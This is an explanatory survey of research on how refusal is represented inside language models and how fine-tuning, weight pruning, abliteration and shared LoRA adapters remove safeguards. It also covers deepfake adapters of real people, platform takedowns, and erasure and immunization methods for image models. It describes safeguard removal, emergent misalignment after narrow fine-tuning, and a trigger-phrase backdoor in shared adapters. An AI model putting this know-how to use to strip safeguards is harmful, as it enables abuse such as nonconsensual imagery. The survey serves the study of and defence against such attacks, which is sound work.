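A model's internal state for each token is a list of numbers. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the state, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the state contains that direction. For example, if states had only two numbers and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), the state (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the state (4, −3) would score 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0.

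*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in the model's internal states largely governed refusal. Removing it led models that had refused nearly all harmful requests to answer many of them. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. This suggests that very different harmful requests lead to refusal through a common signal. The finding concerns internal states, so it doesn't measure how many weights refusal depends on or refusal's intrinsic dimension.

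Later research has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in all the models tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining a dangerous request, pointing out that a question is incomplete, or wrongly refusing a harmless one, and found that each had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

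Yet Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Weakening the safety direction was more selective. It removed most refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

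Two papers differ on how many dimensions control safety refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one dimension is enough to control them and that other refusals have a richer structure. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) finds that one direction does not account for refusal in models with eight billion parameters or more. The papers used different models and different standards for success, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even by the higher estimate, refusal depends on a handful of dimensions out of thousands.

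A model can refuse without such a direction. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) describes modified models that refused harmful requests about as reliably as the originals but did not represent safety as a direction. This protected them against one form of tampering with internal states. They might not withstand fine-tuning, which can change the weights in any way that reduces the training error.

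### Easy to disturb, but not stored in one place

Refusals also seem to depend on a small share of the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of two Llama-2 chat models that mattered to refusals but not to ordinary tasks. Removing under 3% of the weights from the seven-billion-parameter model made it stop refusing almost entirely. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests, which had been 58%, stayed above 50%. Measured by rank, the part critical to refusals was about 2.5%, or fewer than 100 of a matrix's 4,096 directions.

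Three per cent of seven billion is 210 million weights, about a million times as many as the 207 numbers used to fine-tune RoBERTa. These are also only the weights that the researchers could separate from the model's other abilities. When they removed the weights that mattered most to refusals, regardless of what else those weights did, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusing relies on many abilities that the model also needs for other tasks, such as understanding the request.

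Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights most important to refusals would protect them during fine-tuning on harmless data, as it should if refusals depend on a small, separate set of weights. They froze two-thirds of the model's weights, chosen for their importance to refusals. With ten training examples, this reduced the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 53% to 23%, but with 100 examples it reduced the share only from 94% to 89%. Fine-tuning apparently weakened refusals by changing the other weights instead. These figures are much higher than the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues reported for the same model after harmless training, partly because Wei and colleagues counted every answer without refusal wording, even if it contained nothing harmful.

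The strongest evidence against a separate safety region comes from *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which studied five Llama and Qwen models. It tested whether the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights were specific to safety, by keeping only the part of a later fine-tuning change that lay along them. Compared with an equally large change along random directions, this part improved mathematics more after mathematics training and did more harm after harmful training. The directions seemed to be ones in which any training has a large effect.

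They then fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the change that lay along the safety directions. Harmfulness and the new mathematical skill fell together, whereas removing a part that carried only the harm should have left the skill intact. The main directions of change from harmful training also overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from the models' original alignment. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently produce more similar internal states than a harmful set and a harmless set did.

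This finding is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' single direction because the two studies measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the variation in weights or states. A direction can control refusal while accounting for little of that variation, so their comparison could miss it. Their results are still strong evidence against defences that try to protect refusals by restricting changes to a subspace, since anything that blocks harmful training there also blocks useful training.

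Refusals can be easy to disturb even when the components that produce them are spread throughout a model, because the probability of a refusal depends on how its score compares with the alternatives. Suppose that hundreds of components together give an opening apology a score of 8, and the best alternative opening scores 6. If these are the only two choices, the softmax gives the apology a probability of 88%. If ordinary training in being helpful then raises the alternative's score to 9, the apology's probability falls to 27%, even though its own score hasn't changed and the components behind it are undamaged. Guo and colleagues saw something close to this in Llama after harmless training, and it explains why a few refusal examples could reverse the effect.

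Studies also differ on where refusal sits in the network. Guo and colleagues traced the damage mainly to the last layers, where the scores are compared. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal in the middle of the network and in its MLP layers, which process each token separately. Both can be right if the middle layers build the refusal signal and the last layers weigh it against the alternatives.

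### What a rank-1 adapter can do

A small adapter can change more than a model's refusals. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice about narrow subjects such as medicine. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. With other adapters, it appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. But the training sets contained thousands of examples, so the change was not especially quick to learn.

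Springer and colleagues found a possible geometric reason. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical and financial advice moved their two small models along the refusal-sensitive directions about as much as fine-tuning on openly harmful data did. Their measure failed for LoRA, so it can't yet explain why one rank-1 adapter has such broad effects.

Small adapters can also add refusals. Training a model to reason at length often weakens its refusals, and restoring them by fine-tuning all the weights tends to make the model worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA on three reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The adapted models became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones and kept most of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. Rank-1 adapters were enough, and in the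 largest model, adapting one matrix in each of 16 middle layers, out of 48, worked nearly as well as adapting all of them.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model. They measure how many directions a skill really uses by squaring the strengths of a matrix's singular vectors, adding them up and dividing by the largest square. Strengths of 2, 2 and 2 give 12/4 = 3, while 4, 1 and 1 give 18/16, or about 1.1. They call this number intrinsic dimension too, although it differs from the one measured with random subspaces. Under their assumptions, once the adapter has enough rank to learn the new task, the damage to the old skill is at most roughly

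C × (unneeded rank) / (intrinsic dimension of the old skill)

where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. If refusals need rank 1 and the adapter has rank 8, the unneeded rank is 7. An old skill with an intrinsic dimension of 118.5 then loses at most about 6% of C, while one with a dimension of 15.5 could lose 45%. A complex skill such as reasoning should therefore survive better than a simple one.

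One experiment fits this prediction. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman added refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which follows instructions but has no special training in reasoning, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. But that model was also much smaller than the others, so its size may be the reason. The safety tests used direct harmful requests without jailbreaks. They measured how well the models had learned to refuse, not how long the refusals would survive further fine-tuning.

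## What happens to safeguards once users share adapters?

Adapters are small and easy to copy, so one person can remove a safeguard, or add an ability the developer left out, for everyone who downloads the file. The main sites for sharing them include Hugging Face, which hosts models of all kinds, and Civitai, which is for image models.

### Loading, stacking and merging

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on or a close relative. Its matrices must match the model's in size, and the model must contain the features they respond to. People who share adapters therefore settle on a few base models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined 23,947 image models advertised by their makers for uses that at least one of seven large sharing sites bans or restricts. About 95% were LoRA adapters. Where the makers named a base model, 79% had used one of three families, all descended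 from Stable Diffusion.

A user downloads the base model once, which may take several gigabytes, and then adds adapters of a few megabytes each. Many adapters come with trigger words, which the user includes in a prompt to call up the new subject or style. Common programs can load several adapters at once, which is called stacking, and let the user set the strength of each:

W' = W + s₁A₁B₁ + s₂A₂B₂

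Suppose one number in a layer's output would be 10 without adapters. At full strength, the first adapter adds 2 to it and the second subtracts 3. With strengths s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.5, the number becomes 10 + 2 − 1.5 = 10.5. Setting an adapter's strength to zero switches it off.

Merging adds the product of each adapter's matrices to the base weights, which makes the change permanent. Someone who receives only the merged file can't easily tell which adapters went into it. Wang and colleagues found 211 merged models, but they could count only those whose makers disclosed the merging.

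### Adapters that depict real people

Early Stable Diffusion models could produce sexual images from simple prompts but were poor at drawing a particular named person, and adapters fixed this weakness. To measure how many such adapters the public could download, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022, and 80% carried a LoRA tag. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when FLUX came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

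Some of the "celebrities" were hardly public figures. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. That percentage comes from the smaller sample, not from all 34,439 models, but the pattern was similar among Civitai's 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 of which depicted women.

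These figures show what was available, not how people used it. One person may download a file several times and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not determine how many of the models produced sexual content. About 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw", but uploaders had a reason not to advertise sexual content because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. The count also depends on accurate tagging and misses models that people trained and shared privately.

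Wang and colleagues generated images with 170 models sampled from their much broader collection, and another AI model rated how harmful the images were on a scale from 1 to 5. For prompts in the category each model advertised, the average rating was 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the unmodified base models. So the base models already produced much of this material, and the adapters made it somewhat worse. However, the rating did not measure resemblance to a particular person, which is the main thing a deepfake adapter adds.

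### A cost paid once

Making these adapters takes few images and little time. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, and Hawkins and colleagues cite a tutorial that advertised training in 15 minutes on consumer hardware. The celebrity models averaged 433 downloads each, so 15 minutes of training comes to about two seconds per download. A small group of users uploaded many of the models. One user had uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

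The same arithmetic applies to removing a safeguard. If a defence raised the time needed to remove it from 15 minutes to 100 hours, and 433 people downloaded the result, the work would come to about 14 minutes per download. A defence that stops the typical user therefore achieves little if one skilled and persistent person is willing to publish a modified copy. It can still help if nobody thinks the work is worthwhile, or if the modified model performs poorly.

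By 2026, abusers no longer always needed an adapter for each victim, because newer tools could work from a single photograph. One general-purpose model can therefore be used against anyone, and counts of adapters named after celebrities miss this abuse. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied one board of the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos made with AI, nearly all of real people. They estimated that 56% showed people who were not celebrities.

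An automatic detector attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. Wan's developers reported filtering inappropriate content out of the training data, but others have since fine-tuned the model to produce it. Here too, anyone who downloads a fine-tuned version can generate such content without having to train the model themselves.

### Language models without refusals

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000, but that count covered only "abliterated" models, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth.

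Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model that no longer refuses requests isn't necessarily designed for any of these. In early October, the company took down a modified version of Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3, which the uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar advertising were still available a month later, and that the same uploader still offered several unrestricted models. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

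A label is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and often makes them perform worse, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy West Point. Some labelled models also still refuse at times. For example, one uploader reported a refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests. But others may be very capable. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions had been removed.

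Models that don't refuse requests have legitimate uses. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and red teams, who look for weaknesses by acting as attackers, need a model that will do the same. A terrorism researcher told NPR that police could use one to simulate possible attacks. Nobody can observe how people use a model on their own computers, so the evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. For example, a user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI.

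Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, argues that the models are just tools and that restricting them would leave unrestricted AI to the powerful. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but sees a clear difference between that and offering models without safeguards to everyone. Andy Arditi, whose research on refusal directions helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

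Much of this disagreement is about how many people would misuse a ready-made model but would fail to make one or not bother to try. Download counts don't measure that number. It is probably smaller than it was in 2024, because the tools for removing refusals have become much easier to use.

### What platforms have removed

Sharing sites find models harder to moderate than pictures. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) points out that a model can both contain objectionable content and be an open-ended tool. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rules, but an adapter for an actor's face could produce a film poster or pornography, depending on the prompt.

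Until 2025, Civitai mostly regulated what appeared on its own pages. It banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed adapters that could make them, if the sample images were acceptable. It also let users offer payment for models they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice on some of these requests that allowed only non-commercial, "worksafe" images of real people. Civitai could not enforce this condition on someone who ran the finished adapter on their own computer.

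Pressure from payment companies led two model-sharing sites to tighten their rules. In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find (*Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, by the technology news site 404 Media). In May it banned models of real people altogether, citing the payment companies and new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July, also because of payment companies, and called the restriction temporary (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

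Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Users had already begun to save copies. By July 2025, they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, as reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The files had uninformative names, so a moderator who searched Hugging Face for celebrities' names would not have found them. A separate website recorded what each file was.

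Hugging Face's rules were unclear about models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that such models probably broke the rules' ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents. 404 Media found no explicit ban on them in the policy, only a ban on sexual content made without consent.

The AI news site Transformer reported a list of models to Hugging Face in July 2025. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the most active uploaders (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). A year later, Transformer found one user offering more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the accounts from its earlier investigation still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content (*Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump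 cabinet official*).

### Did enforcement reduce access?

Enforcement made the models harder to find, because people could no longer search Civitai for a name and had to know where else to look. But many of the models survived. If Civitai deleted 50,000 and users restored 5,000 to Hugging Face, about a tenth had reappeared there within two months. The share that survived is probably higher, because users were still uploading and other copies existed elsewhere.

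Archives that collect deleted models make removal less effective. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the models in their study were still accessible after the original site had banned them, and that sharing sites had copied 41% from one another. Many of the copies date from 24 April 2025, when one archive added a large batch. Civitai had tightened its rules the day before.

Cui and colleagues looked at models that 4chan users recommended to one another in early 2026 for making sexual images. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original site at least once. Deletion had therefore not cut off this group of users, who were among those most determined to make such images. The 63% figure is not the share of deleted models that survive, because the researchers counted only links that still worked, and people naturally recommend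 files that others can download.

Some activity may have moved elsewhere after Civitai's ban. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in the sharing of models and other tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban. The timing fits, but the rise could have had other causes.

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai in 2024, while Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people on eight sites in 2026. Much of that difference comes from method. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag, but Wang and colleagues searched for words that openly advertised a banned use, which would miss an adapter called "test model". Wang and colleagues also report that uploads to Civitai of the kinds of model they studied barely changed, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. Most of those models had nothing to do with real people, and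 the ban on models of real people came only in May, so these figures are weak evidence of whether it worked.

Removal may work better when a site checks uploads before publishing them. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material and was removing about five to ten a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors. But Wang and colleagues later classed 1,105 models across the eight sites as offering sexual content involving minors, so any success was at best partial. Cui and colleagues conclude that platforms should focus on stopping harmful models before publication, since one download is enough to create a lasting copy.

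### Combining harmless adapters

Sharing may also weaken safeguards by accident, when a user combines adapters whose makers never tested them together. Harmless fine-tuning can make a language model refuse less, and stacking adds one adapter's change to another's. Suppose again that a model scores an opening apology at 8 and the only alternative at 6, so it apologises 88% of the time. If one harmless adapter raises the alternative's score by 1.5, the probability of an apology falls to 62%, and a refusal is still the more likely outcome. If a second adapter does the same and the effects simply add up, the probability falls to 27%, and the model usually won't refuse.

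It is uncertain whether real adapters behave like this. Their effects add up exactly within a single matrix, but the network's non-linear functions can later amplify or cancel them, and the second adapter might even strengthen refusals. The experiments that showed refusals weakening after harmless training tested only one round of fine-tuning at a time. Researchers have combined adapters for image models, up to 50 of them in Concept Sliders, but they tested picture quality and control, not safeguards.

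Testing every combination of adapters in advance is impractical. A collection of 10,000 adapters contains almost 50 million pairs, before anyone varies their strengths or adds a third. A company that stacks or merges adapters can instead test the combination it plans to use, at the strengths it has chosen. That test can still miss deliberate sabotage. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a shared adapter can behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and then produce a picture its maker chose.

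## Do concepts erased from an image model stay erased?

Concept erasure edits an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style, such as nudity, guns or one artist's way of painting. It usually works well at first, but fine-tuning often brings the concept back, sometimes even when the training pictures don't show it. Some researchers therefore add immunization, which alters a model before release so that fine-tuning it for a chosen harmful use works badly.

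*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorts erasure methods into three groups. Some train the model against its own guidance signal, some change what the model attends to, and some calculate new attention weights with a formula.

### Training against the guidance signal

The best-known method of the first kind is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built from the model's own noise estimates. A frozen copy of the model estimates the noise in a half-finished picture with and without the concept's name as the prompt, and the difference is the direction in which the name pushes the picture. ESD trains the model to go the opposite way:

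```
new ε(x, c)  →  old ε(x) − η × [old ε(x, c) − old ε(x)]
```

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the concept's name, each ε is a noise estimate and η sets how strongly the model is pushed away from the concept. Suppose that at some point in the picture the old model estimates the noise as 0.50 with no prompt and 0.60 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the target is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and with η = 3 it is 0.50 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.20. After training on such targets, the model responds to the prompt "Van Gogh" by steering the picture away from his style.

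Gandikota and colleagues derived this target from a statement about probabilities. They wanted the new model to produce each picture with a probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where P(x) is the picture's old probability and P(c | x) is how likely the old model considers it to be an example of the concept. Take two pictures that were equally likely before, one that the model rates 80% likely to be a Van Gogh and one that it rates 1% likely. With η = 1, dividing by 0.8 and by 0.01 makes the first picture 80 times less likely than the second.

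ESD needs only the name of the concept to erase, because the model generates its own training images. When ESD trains the cross-attention layers, which feed the prompt into the model, it removes Van Gogh's style from images whose prompts name him and barely affects other artists. When it trains the other layers instead, it removes the concept even if the prompt doesn't mention it, which works better for erasing nudity.

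On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 796 with exposed body parts, and ESD cut that to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, still made 417. When ESD erased ten kinds of object one at a time, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were still recognised most often after being erased, because ESD mostly removed their crosses and left the buildings. Raising η, which controls the strength of the erasure, from 1 to 10 removed 92% of the nudity instead of 83%, but cut the accuracy of ordinary object pictures by 34% instead of 7%.

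Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as safe for open release. They wrote that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights" because it changes the weights. This holds for someone who only runs the model, but the team did not test what happens when someone fine-tunes it.

### Changing attention

Methods such as Forget-Me-Not train the cross-attention layers so that the concept's word receives less attention. *All but One* (2023) describes the training penalty, which grows with the attention the word receives. In the earlier example of a cat on a sofa, training that lowers the score for "cat" from 2 to −2 would cut its share of the attention from 88% to 12%. The model may still hold everything it needs to draw a cat, but the word now has little influence.

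Unified Concept Editing (UCE) instead changes what the word contributes, by rewriting the key and value matrices so that an erased name produces the same output as a more general term. A celebrity's name might then act like "a person". UCE needs no repeated training, because a formula gives the best new matrix directly. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that the formula balances three aims: redirecting the erased concepts, preserving a list of others, and keeping the matrix close to the original.

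For one erased concept and no list of others to preserve, the solution given in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) simplifies to

W = W₀ + (v − W₀c) cᵀ / (λ + |c|²)

where W₀ is the old matrix, c is the vector for the erased name, v is the output that the name should now produce, and λ sets how strongly the matrix resists change. Suppose that c has length 1, λ is 0.1, and one number in the output for this name is 5 but should be 1. The new output is 5 − 4/1.1 = 1.36, which is close to the target. A word whose vector is at right angles to c keeps its old output. A word that partly overlaps with c, by 0.5, has its output lowered by 4 × 0.5/1.1 = 1.82, which is why the full method needs a list of concepts to preserve.

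The change to the matrix has rank 1, so erasing a celebrity's name this way is about as small an edit as a rank-1 adapter makes.

MACE combines both approaches. It trains a LoRA adapter for each concept and then merges the adapters with a formula, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts at once, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

UCE, and ESD when it trains only cross-attention, leave the rest of the image network unchanged. The layers that can draw the face or the style remain, and only the link from the name to the picture has changed. ESD's other version changes more of the network, but it also starts with a model that has learned the concept and briefly trains it to behave differently. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested whether the ability survives by fine-tuning models after ESD or UCE had erased objects from them. A small amount of training restored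 the objects in high quality after either method.

### Concepts that return by accident

Erased concepts can also return without anyone trying to restore them. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this concept resurgence. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on other material of the same general kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of different celebrities. The table shows how often, in per cent, four of these models produced the unwanted content before and after this fine-tuning.

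| Method | Celebrities, before | After | Objects, before | After | Unsafe content, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

EraseDiff, which also works by fine-tuning, had erased the celebrities and objects almost perfectly, so a good score at release is a poor guide to how long an erasure will last. Erased concepts sometimes appeared even in response to prompts for other things, as when a model with cars erased generated one from a prompt for an aeroplane.

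UCE's erasures hardly weakened. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this is because UCE ties the name directly to a general term and changes only cross-attention. When they fine-tuned the UCE models with LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights, they found no resurgence. But UCE had barely reduced unsafe content to begin with. A celebrity's face depends heavily on one name, while violence can appear in response to thousands of prompts that never mention it. UCE's durability therefore mainly helps with concepts that people ask for by name.

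The new training pictures in these tests were unrelated only in a narrow sense. Learning to draw some celebrities probably involves many of the same weights as drawing others. Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed the role of such overlap in a simplified, linear diffusion model. If fine-tuning pushes the weights even slightly along the erased directions, they proved, the weights must move along them by at least

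2 √(1 − a) √γ / (aλ + 1 − a)

where γ measures the overlap between the new task and the erased concept, λ is how much the new pictures vary along the erased directions, and a is close to 1 when a picture contains little noise. With a = 0.9 and a small overlap of γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.06 if λ is 1, but 0.58 if λ is 0.01. The same slight push moves the weights nine times as far when the new pictures contain almost nothing of the erased concept, because little in the training data holds those weights in place. Real image models aren't linear, so the proof offers a possible explanation and not a prediction.

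Li, Xiong and colleagues used training material much less related to the erased concept. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs, using DreamBooth, LoRA or Custom Diffusion. The next table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced a gun. The last two columns are for prompts that a program optimised to bring the gun back.

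| Method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion | Optimised prompts, before | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 51 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 36 | 48 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 | 30 | 32 | 28 | 64 | 70 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 36 | 56 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 16 |

Fine-tuning the ESD model on four pictures of a dog made guns twelve times as common in its images. That is still far smaller than the increase for the celebrities, as one would expect if overlap between the old and new material matters. A few of the differences are too small to mean much, since the figures for ordinary prompts all move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 prompts per test. The measures also disagree in places. With a second kind of optimised prompt, the rate of guns in the ESD model fell from 47% to 24% after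 DreamBooth.

### Erasure designed to survive fine-tuning

The last two methods in the table try to prevent accidental relearning. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) introduced ResAlign, which takes later fine-tuning into account while it erases. Running a full round of fine-tuning after every small change to the model would take too much computation, so ResAlign approximates the result as the set of weights that best balances fitting the new data against staying close to the starting point. It then adjusts the starting point so that the model still rarely produces unsafe content after fine-tuning. It also varies the simulated fine-tuning to prepare for more than one kind of user.

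Li, Xiong and colleagues' own method, SHACE, controls which part of the network stores the erasure. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each combining information in its own way. The team first fine-tuned ordinary models on harmless subjects and recorded which heads kept producing nearly the same output. They found that when an erased model is fine-tuned, these stable heads tend to end up closer to their original behaviour than other heads do, so an erasure stored in them would be easy to lose. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads while it erases a concept, so that the erasure has to be stored in the other weights.

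SHACE did well in tests it was not tuned for. When the new subject was a person or a vase, guns appeared in 4% of SHACE's pictures, compared with 10% and 12% of ResAlign's. With two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads, guns again appeared in 4% of SHACE's pictures, compared with 14% and 12% of ResAlign's.

The tests are good evidence that freezing part of the attention layers during erasure helps, but weak evidence that it matters which part. With no heads frozen, guns came back in 34% of pictures after DreamBooth. Freezing the 30 most stable heads reduced this to 6%, but freezing 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, reduced it to 4%. Freezing the most stable heads did work better on optimised prompts, where guns appeared in 16% of pictures, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable, but most of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning.

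Neither method is meant to stop someone from deliberately restoring the concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues state that SHACE, like other erasure methods that edit the weights, is not generally guaranteed to withstand fine-tuning on pictures of the erased concept itself.

### Immunization

Immunization takes on that harder case. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, showed why it was needed: models from which ESD had erased ten kinds of object produced the erased object in only 1.3% of pictures, but in 45.5% after a short round of LoRA training on it. They proposed to prepare a model against this by having it train against a simulated attacker. IMMA solves two problems, one inside the other:

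```
Defender:  choose the weights θ that make L(θ, φ*) as large as possible
Attacker:  φ* is the adapter φ that makes L(θ, φ) as small as possible
```

L is the model's error on pictures of the harmful concept. The attacker looks for the adapter that best reproduces the concept, and the defender looks for weights to release that make even that adapter do badly. If one step of the attacker's training cuts the error from 1.0 to 0.3 with the current weights, but only to 0.9 with slightly different ones, the defender moves towards the second set and the attacker tries again from there. In practice, IMMA lets the attacker take only one step per round and changes only the cross-attention layers.

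The attacker's part is essential, because when Zheng and Yeh only made the model as bad as possible at the harmful concept, they also ruined its ability to learn harmless subjects. With the full method, the ten erased objects appeared in 2.2% of pictures after the same LoRA training, but recognition of the other objects still fell sharply, from 70.6% to 49.3%.

IMMA protects against one concept at a time. MIMA, from *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024), simulates an attack for each of several concepts, merges the resulting weights, and searches for a single set of starting weights that makes every one of those concepts hard to learn.

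Another weakness is that a simulated attacker takes only a few training steps, while a real one may take thousands. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLAMP, which is designed to withstand longer attacks by making harmful training "contractive", meaning that each step is at most a fixed fraction of the length of the one before. If the first step has length 1 and every later step is half as long as the last, the total distance stays below 2 even after thousands of steps.

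To compare such methods, Zheng and Yeh defined the similarity gap ratio:

(similarity without immunization − similarity with it) / similarity without immunization

Each similarity score compares the attacker's pictures with examples of the target concept. Suppose that after fine-tuning, an ordinary model's pictures score 0.60 for similarity to an artist's work and an immunized model's score 0.48. The ratio is (0.60 − 0.48)/0.60 = 20%. If the immunized model's pictures score 0.63 instead, the ratio is −5%, so the immunized model learned the style better than the ordinary one.

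Any two pictures have something in common, so even a complete failure to learn a style gives a ratio well below 100%. A ratio of 20% therefore doesn't mean that immunization stops a fifth of attacks. For eight artists, IMMA's average ratio was about 6% using CLIP to measure similarity and about 24% using DINO. Yet all 30 people in a user study judged the pictures from the model without IMMA to be closer to the artists' work.

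### When the real fine-tuning differs from the simulation

A defender has to guess how an attacker will train the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested what happens when the guess is wrong. They took models immunized against learning particular artists' styles and changed the attack's data, training settings or starting point, one at a time. The table gives average similarity gap ratios, in per cent, over five artists for IMMA and CLAMP and over four groups of artists for MIMA.

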